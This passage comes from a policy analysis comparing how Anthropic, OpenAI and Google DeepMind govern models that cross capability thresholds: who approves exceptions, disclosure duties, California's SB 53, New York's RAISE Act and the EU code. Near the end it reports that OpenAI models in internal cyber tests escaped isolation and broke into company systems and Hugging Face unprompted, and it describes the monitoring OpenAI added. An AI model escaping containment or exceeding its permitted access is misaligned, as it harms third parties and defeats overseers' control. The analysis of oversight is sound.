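If A and B add safeguards first, C's model becomes the only one open to misuse, and its marginal risk rises from zero to five points even though the model itself has not changed. A company's marginal risk therefore depends heavily on what it assumes its competitors will do.

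The argument also depends on attackers being able to switch between models. It is weaker when the danger comes from the models themselves. If each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, the combined risk is about 5.9% from three models and 4.0% from two. Each developer therefore adds about 1.9 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only one, so competitors' weak safeguards do little to justify its own. A developer could still argue that staying in the race lets it make other models safer, but it would need separate evidence of that influence.

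Anthropic's current policy is better at keeping adequate safeguards in place than at getting companies to adopt them. If A, B and C all had this policy, each would plan to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but all three could go without the stronger safeguards indefinitely, because the promises to delay do not cover the weapons thresholds. Even if their models had crossed the threshold for automated research, all three could go ahead, because none would be in the lead or have competitors with strong safeguards to match. If all three already had adequate safeguards, the promise to match competitors would discourage each from weakening them.

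OpenAI's conditions would block the circular argument if all three developers followed them strictly. The developers cannot each be more protective than the other two, so the least protective one could never use the provision. If all three started with full safeguards, one would have to break its own rules before the others could lower their safeguards. Under Anthropic's old footnote, two developers could each have lowered their safeguards because they expected the other to do so. Google's security test would allow the circular argument, because three companies with equally weak security would all match one another.

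The weak point in Anthropic's definition is the word "unavoidably". Three developers could each treat the risk from the other two as unavoidable, even though they could remove most of it by acting together. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore have to show that it tried to get the others to act. Of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only Anthropic requires itself to report on such efforts when it uses the argument. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's advocacy for stronger regulation still fell short of what its own reasoning required.

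## Who must approve going ahead

Someone in the company has to judge whether an interim measure is good enough, or whether a competitor's weak safeguards justify lower ones at the company. Others may advise on the decision, veto it or review it afterwards. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose decides, and at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together. Google does not name the body that accepts the risk.

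### Anthropic's two executives

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic used the same procedure to decide whether a model was far enough below a threshold and whether the ASL-3 safeguards were adequate. Staff wrote a report recommending whether to deploy the model, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They usually sought expert comments only to improve later assessments, but on high-stakes issues they would probably seek them before deciding. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward".

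Interim measures followed a shorter procedure, with no formal report or expert comments. The two executives could act without first sharing their plan with the board and the trust, and they did not need either body's approval.

On the natural reading, both executives had to approve an interim measure, so the RSO could block one that the chief executive wanted. The strength of that veto depends on how independent the RSO is. The RSO is an Anthropic employee, and neither version of the policy specifies who appoints or can dismiss them. The RSO also interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it and receives staff reports of possible breaches. Staff can now send such reports to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO.

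Anthropic has also narrowed the RSO's job description. In version 2.2, the RSO was responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", primarily through the policy. In version 3.4, the RSO is responsible for implementing the policy. The RSO therefore has weaker grounds to object to a dangerous plan that the rules allow, especially now that the rules allow more.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. After receiving all the available feedback, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide on the adequacy of the risk assessment and on "any downstream deployment or development plans".

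In the ordinary process, the two executives now share the report with the board and the trust "promptly" after approving it, and the policy no longer requires them to do so before the company goes ahead. The board presumably keeps its normal authority over the chief executive, but the policy gives it no explicit power to reverse the decision.

In exchange, the board and the trust gained a veto over Risk Reports in which marginal risk plays "a major role", which they did not have in version 2.2. The veto depends on the type of argument Anthropic uses, not on the size of the risk. If a report found that a model posed a high absolute risk but justified releasing it mainly by its value to medical research, and mentioned competitors only in support, the two executives could approve it alone. The policy does not specify who judges whether an argument about competitors plays a major role, so in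 practice the executives may make that judgement too.

The veto also covers only Risk Reports, and Anthropic may start using a model internally between reports. The RSO's duties include approving such use, but the policy does not specify how the board and the trust would approve it if the company relied on marginal risk before the next report.

### External review of Anthropic's decisions

Since version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, the trust can also request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic consults the board about the choice of reviewers but does not need the board's approval.

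Unless the trust requests one, Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the trust can each determine that the omissions are that serious. The trust can request a review regardless of the model's capabilities or the redactions. It could, for example, request one for a model whose only new danger is its help with biological weapons.

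To be independent, a reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors must also have no financial interest in the company, and must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone there. Anthropic also looks for reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewers see a report redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it. They then comment publicly on its reasoning, main claims and redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

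However, reviewers have no veto, and their comments may come too late to affect the decision. Suppose the two executives approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the trust the next day. Anthropic must give the reviewers the report by 9 March and ask them to comment within 30 days, by 8 April. By then, the model could have been in use for more than five weeks. If the decision relied heavily on marginal risk, the trust could wait for the comments before giving its approval, but the policy does not require this. Anthropic calls external review an experiment. It is working towards a process in which reviewers finish before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later make that a requirement.

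### From OpenAI's advisory group to its chief executive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) approves the threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm, and determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Later in the process, it can only make recommendations about deployment and safeguards. OpenAI expects it to keep these "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

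The framework gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore cannot stop a release by objecting or by delaying its advice.

The leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year, and the leadership can then reappoint them. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some continuity, but they also mean that a member who often opposes launches could lose the position within a year. The group can consult independent experts but does not have to, and those experts have no veto either.

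Anthropic's board has less explicit power than OpenAI's. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has access to the decision-making process and can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. The board can reverse a decision and order a different course of action. But the leadership can act without waiting for the committee, and the board can only partly undo a release, since customers may already have used the model to cause harm.

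The fast-track review for rapidly developing risks changes neither who decides nor the standard for safeguards.

The framework is less clear about who ends a halt in development. It describes the advisory group's reviews mostly in terms of deployments and sets out no separate approval for resuming training of a model at the Critical level. The general rule that the leadership makes all final decisions presumably applies. When OpenAI announced that it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August 2026, it did not say who had approved the restart.

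For the purposes of EU rules, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also makes the board of the company's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk. It does not state that this board must approve a release, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on deployments.

### Google's unnamed governance body

At Google, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept the risk and, at a critical capability level (CCL), the safety case. Once a model is in use, staff must also send this body any material update to the safety case.

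External releases and some internal uses must wait for this body to accept the risk, so it can veto them. Google does not say who sits on it, whether its members also run the products that depend on the model, or whether different bodies deal with different risks. It also does not say who makes the final decision to launch once the body has accepted the risk.

Google does not say who must approve some decisions, including the response plan that follows an alert and the judgement that security below the recommended level is adequate. That judgement matters most for continued training, which requires no other safeguard.

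Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added a one-paragraph section on governance. According to the section, Google has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and reducing risks "across all levels of the organization", and its legal, compliance and safety reviews include procedures for escalating problems. The section does not set out who is responsible for what or how escalation works. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds that the framework does not specify when outside experts take part, what role they have or what information they receive.

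Google may have detailed internal rules on all of this, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot check whether the right people approved a safety case.

### The four powers compared

The table shows who has each power when a company wants to go ahead.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto | Who can review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interim measures under RSP 2.2 | No adviser required | Chief executive and RSO | No other body | Board and trust receive the plan, with no stated power over it |
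| Anthropic, Risk Report under RSP 3.4 | Internal experts and, usually, outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | No other body | Board and trust receive the report; the trust can request external review |
| Anthropic, Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Internal experts and, usually, outsiders | Chief executive and RSO, subject to the veto | Board and trust, each separately | External reviewers, if the trust requests it or the policy requires it |
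| OpenAI, deployment of a High or Critical model | SAG | Chief executive or a designated person | Nobody whose consent is required in advance | Board committee can review; the board can reverse |
| Google, external release at a CCL | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed | Not stated | Unnamed governance body | The same body, if the safety case changes materially |

### Should executives grant their own exceptions?

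The chief executives of these companies are responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. They may have to delay a product if they find a substitute safeguard inadequate, but not if they find it adequate. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that its safety goals may require sacrifices and "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

The usual reply is that executives and their staff have the best information and can act on it quickly. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 supports the point about speed. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and told the public the next day. OpenAI also lets staff below the leadership act. It explained later that month that its safety, security and research teams are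 expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority monitoring alert is false.

But both examples involve giving a warning or stopping work. A company needs to be able to stop a dangerous activity within minutes, and a board that meets occasionally can't act that fast. A new release is rarely so urgent, and delaying it a few days while a second body considers it would usually do little harm compared with the risks these frameworks address.

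An interim measure can make a released model safer or serve as grounds for releasing a new one. Suppose a company discovers that a model already in public use has crossed a weapons threshold, and executives want to block all its answers about dangerous viruses. Waiting for the board would leave the model unprotected, so the executives should be able to impose the block alone. If they want to use the same block to justify launching a new model before its classifiers are ready, they can wait for approval. Version 2.2 gave the two executives the same authority in both cases.

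The information argument is also weaker than it appears. Under version 2.2, Anthropic already sent its board and trust the full report before an ordinary decision took effect. It now gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and almost complete versions to outside reviewers when it conducts an external review. If these readers can assess the evidence, a board can too, though it may need expert help and still depends on staff to include unfavourable results.

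The main benefit of a veto is that executives would have to persuade people who did not make the original plan. It does not guarantee caution, since directors may also care about the company's commercial success. Anthropic requires two bodies to approve heavy reliance on marginal-risk arguments, so it accepts that some decisions are worth the delay that approval causes. Requiring the same approval whenever the company goes ahead despite a high absolute risk, whichever argument it uses, would be consistent with this.

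### Changing the policy instead of making an exception

Who controls amendments matters as much as who controls individual decisions, because a company that cannot meet a requirement can also change it. Unlike an exception, an amendment applies to later models too and leaves the company with no breach to explain.

The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments to Anthropic's policy, and the board must approve them, though it does not have to approve an ordinary Risk Report. The trust only advises on amendments, so under the policy's own rules the board could remove the trust's veto over marginal-risk reports without the trust's consent. Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, whereas version 2.2 required it to publish beforehand.

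In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Anthropic then also excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The company considered these employees a minor risk, and the change log contains no evidence that it would have failed the earlier standard. But if its protections against these employees had fallen short, the amendment would have brought it into compliance without any new protection or interim measure. Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026, which changed when the related duties begin.

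OpenAI handles amendments the same way as other decisions, so the person who can approve a release can also approve a change to a rule that would block it.

In April 2025 OpenAI used this power to replace its rule against releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The new framework allows the release of more dangerous models if their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI explained that the "medium" level had played no practical part in its work, and that reducing a model's risk generally does not require reducing its abilities. That is a reasonable argument for a different rule, but the change also replaced a fixed limit with the leadership's judgement. Experts were divided over the changes, and several praised the company for publishing its update voluntarily.

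OpenAI's lawyers control the process for amending its separate legal framework. Safety staff, lawyers and executives can propose changes. The company presents material changes to the board committee and the Irish board "for oversight", wording that does not clearly require their approval.

Google's amendment rule is the least specific. "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each new version, but Google does not say whether they can reject it.

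None of the three companies rules out applying an amendment to a model that has already crossed a threshold, so each can lower a requirement during the interim period, when it has the most to gain from doing so.

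## Who must be told

When a model crosses a threshold without its required safeguards, the executives who approve going ahead know about it, but governments and the public, who would bear most of the harm, may not. A government with early warning could alert software companies or prepare for an attack, but none of the three frameworks in force guarantees that warning. The laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly require reports when something has gone wrong, and a dangerous ability alone is usually not enough to require one.

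### The government notice in Anthropic's old policy

Anthropic made the clearest promise, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's baseline. This applied if a model crossed a threshold, and also if Anthropic could not rule out a crossing, because the policy required it to treat both cases the same way. On a plain reading, the notice was due in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

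The promise had no deadline, and Anthropic did not specify which agency it would notify or what it would say. The promise applied when a model needed a certain level of protection, whether or not the model already had it. Anthropic could therefore have given notice without mentioning that any safeguards were missing.

When Anthropic released a model, it would publish summaries of its reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. If it kept training a model or released it only to a few users, it would "likely" share the test details with a US government body instead. Staff with ordinary clearance also received summaries, and a smaller group saw almost complete versions of the reports.

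The policy set no deadline for Anthropic to share its plans for interim measures with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic did have to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. Going ahead without the required safeguards or an adequate substitute would have been such a breach. Version 3.4 keeps a similar duty and adds that Anthropic "may" tell the public about a serious breach. The duty now has less effect in the interim period, because going ahead without the safeguards often doesn't breach the policy.

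### Risk Reports and the 30-day rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer contains a promise to notify a government that a model has crossed a threshold. The change log records no such removal after February 2026, so Anthropic must have removed the promise in that month's rewrite. The nearest commitment is Anthropic's plan to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could do that without revealing which model had crossed the threshold or when.

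Governments may still find out in other ways. Anthropic (2026) lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations that have tested its models. But an agency that tests a model may not learn about the company's security or gaps in its safeguards.

Anthropic has replaced the old notice mainly with publication. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must discuss whether its models have crossed its thresholds. Since July 2026, each report has had a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the report is complete for anything after that date. It made this change so that staff would not have to add very recent events to a long document at the last minute.

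The gap between a report's coverage date and its publication can add a month to the public's wait. Suppose a report covers events up to 1 June and appears on 1 July. If a safeguard fails on 2 June, Anthropic can leave the failure out of that report and discuss it in the next one, which may not appear until 1 January. The public would then learn of the failure almost seven months after it happened.

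Anthropic must publish sooner when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same applies when it internally uses a model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that it has such a model in use, and the policy sets no time limit for deciding this. If staff started using a model on 1 April and Anthropic recognised the greater risk on 15 May, the analysis would be due on 14 June, more than ten weeks after use began. Even so, the 30-day limit is the only fixed deadline in the three current frameworks for telling the public about an unreleased model.

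### Redactions and access for staff

Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, or for other reasons it does not list. Since version 3.4, it must disclose that each redaction exists. It only "aims" to justify each one briefly, and expects many of the justifications to be very general. Readers would know that something was missing, but might not know whether it was a trade secret or a weakness in the safeguards.

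Anthropic's staff see more of the report than the public does. At least 200 employees must receive the complete report, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete report. Anthropic said it restricted access because the company was growing and some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely.

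The reason for redacting the report is plausible, since a full description of a security gap would help a thief. But redaction also leaves fewer people able to notice when the public version is misleading. Anthropic relies on employees who have read the complete report to object if the redactions hide too much. Two hundred readers can do this if they include people outside the teams that wrote the report, but the policy does not specify who the readers must be.

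The trust may hear about a crossing before the report is finished, because its regular briefings cover model training, test results and safeguards.

### OpenAI's disclosures at launch

OpenAI's main disclosure applies to "major deployments", a term the Preparedness Framework does not define. For these, OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

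Tying publication to deployment works reasonably well for High models, because they need sufficient safeguards before release, but badly for Critical ones. If a model reaches Critical during training and OpenAI halts its development as the framework requires, the model is not deployed and OpenAI does not have to publish anything. The framework did not oblige OpenAI to issue its public warning about Astra in August 2026.

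The only other public notice the framework requires is an acknowledgement when OpenAI formally lowers its safeguards because of a competitor.

OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, but they have to know that there is something to request. No rule requires anyone to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee when a model crosses a capability threshold, although the committee can demand reports.

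OpenAI's framework does not require the company to notify any government. It says OpenAI will consult "appropriate US government actors" when it strengthens safeguards against nuclear and radiological risks, because much of the relevant information is classified.

### Google's "aim to share"

Of the three current frameworks, only Google's covers telling governments about a model that lacks safeguards. If Google concludes that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aims to share" relevant information with appropriate authorities where this will help make frontier AI safer.

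That sentence leaves Google to decide whether the risk is material, which authorities are appropriate and whether telling them would help. The word "unmitigated" is the hardest to interpret. During an interim period, a developer will often have some protection, such as a filter that catches most dangerous requests. Google could then regard the risk as partly mitigated and conclude that the provision does not apply, even if the remaining risk is serious.

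The information Google gives a government "may include" the model's characteristics, the test results and Google's plans for reducing the risk. Google does not promise to share any of these, and it sets no deadline. Google "may also consider" informing other outside organisations. The framework does not commit Google to telling its staff or the public, although the company publishes model cards and safety reports.

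The wording of each commitment matters because a company that only "aims" to do something has not broken its word if it fails.

| Framework | Who is told | Wording | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | A US government body | "Will" notify if a model needs more than ASL-2 | No deadline |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Board and trust | "Will" share the plan for interim measures | No deadline |
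| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | The public | "Will" publish Risk Reports, and separate analyses of some riskier models | Every three to six months; within 30 days of the finding for internal models |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Board and trust | "Will" share the approved Risk Report | Promptly after approval |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | At least 200 employees | "Will" share the unredacted report | No deadline |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | The public | "Will" release results for major deployments | No deadline |
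| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Employees | "May" request a summary | On request |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Government authorities | "Aim to" share relevant information | No deadline |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Other outside organisations | "May also consider" disclosure | No deadline |

### California's SB 53

State law now sets some of the deadlines that the companies left out. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

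The law requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines four kinds of incident:

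- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The list does not include crossing a capability threshold, with or without safeguards. Even the theft of the weights of a model that could help build weapons would not be reportable under the first heading until somebody was hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

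Only the last kind of incident can occur before any harm. It could apply during an interim period if, for example, a model used for research hid its actions from the software monitoring it. But this category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and developers are most likely to see such behaviour first in those tests.

California's Office of Emergency Services may learn of a crossing by a slower route. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to it. If a company has found that a model it uses internally could cause a catastrophe, the finding should appear in the next summary. This is the closest the law comes to requiring notice of an interim period.

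The route covers risks from internal use, so it may miss a model whose only danger is that outsiders could steal it or misuse it after release. The law does not specify how detailed a summary must be. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The law explicitly permits the state to pass incident reports on to the federal government, but does not explicitly permit it to pass on these summaries. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report covering only incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form.

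The public learns more when a large developer releases a model, because the developer must by then have published a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving the model to another organisation mainly for testing or development does not count as a release. The company can redact sensitive material, as Anthropic can in its Risk Reports, but under stricter conditions. According to AGORA's text, the law limits the reasons for redaction and requires the company to explain its redactions as far as those reasons allow and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

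Employees provide another check because SB 53 legally protects whistleblowers. An employee who has read an unredacted report could alert the authorities to a danger that the company did not have to report. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed, according to the same Assembly analysis.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York was still considering its own bill when California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026, developers were preparing for its duties but did not yet have to meet them.

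The act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The shorter deadline will help only after an incident, and the act, like SB 53, does not count a model crossing its company's own capability threshold as one.

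### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to report models that cross a threshold, but the threshold is based on computing power rather than dangerous abilities. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 training operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk". The Commission therefore learns about the model well before anyone knows whether it can help build a weapon.

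The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their further duties under the act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, mainly through model reports and serious incident reports. A sample framework by METR (2025) for an imaginary developer also has separate sections for model reports and for responding to serious incidents.

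In Europe, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If weak security during an interim period led to a theft of weights, the developer could have to report it in Europe but not in California, because the European rule applies even if no one is injured.

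The other channel is the Model Report, which explains why a developer considers a model's risks acceptable. The AI Office receives it around the time the model goes on the EU market. The report may need updating if the model turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought. OpenAI says it will reassess the risk and then update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", which could happen through more training or a serious incident. Once the update is finished, the developer has five business days to send it to the AI Office.

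This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to requiring a report when a model crosses a threshold, because finding that a released model has reached a higher threshold would often undermine the case for its safety. The developer still has some control over the timing, since the five days begin only when it has finished the update. A developer generally needs no Model Report for a model that is still in training or that it uses only for its own research.

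OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report on its most capable model needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if, among other things, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That avoids duplicate paperwork, but the planned model could be late.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Does a crossing alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
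| SB 53, summaries of internal-use risk | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | No, but a summary may reveal it |
| SB 53, transparency report | The public | By the time of release | No |
| RAISE Act, safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |
| EU code, serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
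| EU code, Model Report | AI Office | Around release; updates within five business days of completion | Only if it undermines the case for a model already on the market |

Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. Under SB 53, California can allow developers to follow federal rules on reporting incidents instead of its own, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent.

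### Separate compliance documents

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document for this purpose and kept their older policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Google's framework mentions no separate document. Version 3.1 covers several subjects that SB 53 requires, including governance and high-risk internal use, so it may serve as both Google's own policy and its SB 53 framework.

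One reason for keeping two documents is that the laws define the risks differently. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model with dangerous hacking skills could therefore reach a tier in the compliance framework without crossing any threshold in the policy.

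OpenAI's document has no separate section on the interim period, and its nearest provision is the rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. The top tier for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word but leaves out the order to halt development. The document also does not require OpenAI to report that a model has reached a tier. After an incident, staff check which reports the law requires and whether any other "external outreach is advisable".

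Anthropic says its compliance framework covers risk tiers, safeguards, model weight protection and incident response. Its description includes no special rule for a model that reaches a tier before the safeguards are ready.

The choice of document affects what California can enforce. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the document SB 53 obliges it to follow. The state could seek a penalty if OpenAI broke the deployment rule in that framework, but it would have a weaker case if OpenAI ignored the order to halt at Critical, which appears only in the Preparedness Framework. Its case would also be weaker if Anthropic broke the promises to delay in its voluntary policy.

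SB 53 also partly applies to the older policies, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company that publicly claimed to have halted training while continuing it could break that rule, whichever document contained its original promise to halt. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it gives developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures. They also have this flexibility in the interim period, because each company writes the rules it must obey. Lawmakers also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the strictest duties.

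## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

Astra, released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level. It is therefore the first test of the company's rule to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training that summer but let other training continue, and the first pause began before the company had warned that Astra might be Critical.

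### The Hugging Face incident

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the first pause came in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models had got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

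OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests to measure their full hacking ability. It later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. That is only partly reassuring, because a company cannot measure a model's full ability with those safeguards in place. During such tests it has to rely on isolation and monitoring instead, but OpenAI was not monitoring every test in which a model could use tools.

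Astra played no part in the incident, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training too while it secured its infrastructure. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### The first notice

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and on test results from the previous few days. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and tests. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra, and to recommend security controls to outside testers.

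OpenAI compared this with June 2025, when it described how it was preparing for models approaching the High threshold in biology. It had less warning this time, because it had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only six months earlier, in February 2026, and it was already training Astra when the results came in. If Astra had the Critical capability by then, OpenAI had developed it without the safeguards it requires during the development of such a model.

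### What OpenAI paused

On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account and said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". That account and the 1 September post together show several overlapping pauses.

| Activity | How long OpenAI paused it | What had to be in place first |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | From immediately after the Hugging Face incident; code execution returned "fairly quickly" in a more limited form | A separate check of whether each workload could resume safely |
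| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks | Better isolation and network controls, wider monitoring and stronger alignment training |
| Other Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | From 7 August; a significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August | The strictest level of security |
| The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks, ending on 28 August | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
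| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still paused on 1 September | Not stated |

Work on Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI ran smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Some Astra training already met the new security requirements and could go ahead.

The two posts give no start dates for the two-week pause or the hold on the largest run. If the pause began in July, as Condon's report implies, at least its first week came before the warning about Astra. OpenAI attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident, so it cannot count as a response to the Critical threshold.

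OpenAI held back the largest run for longer, but it says the larger runs it held back were for "future versions of Astra". The pause would therefore have delayed Astra's successors more than the model that customers received in September. It is also unclear whether the largest run had already started, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" a large run, presumably the same one.

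### The new safeguards and their cost

OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model. It also put more barriers between risky work and the internet, designed so that a single compromised component could not reach the outside or other internal networks. It reduced access rights for staff and systems, and began using its own models to test the barriers continuously. The company reports that these measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

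The new monitoring has several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI has applied this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools since 7 August.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies substantially between tasks. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because unmonitored work needs no extra computing power. Even so, a company in a close race has an obvious reason to save that computing power, and OpenAI had not monitored all of its models' work before the incident.

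OpenAI also began applying its alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning. For example, it improved the systems that score a model's behaviour so that they discourage unsafe actions more reliably, and trained models to be more honest about what they had done.

OpenAI expects AI models to take over most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Other models already played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This could help safeguards keep pace with capabilities, but a flaw in the supervising model could also affect the safety of the next one.

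### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
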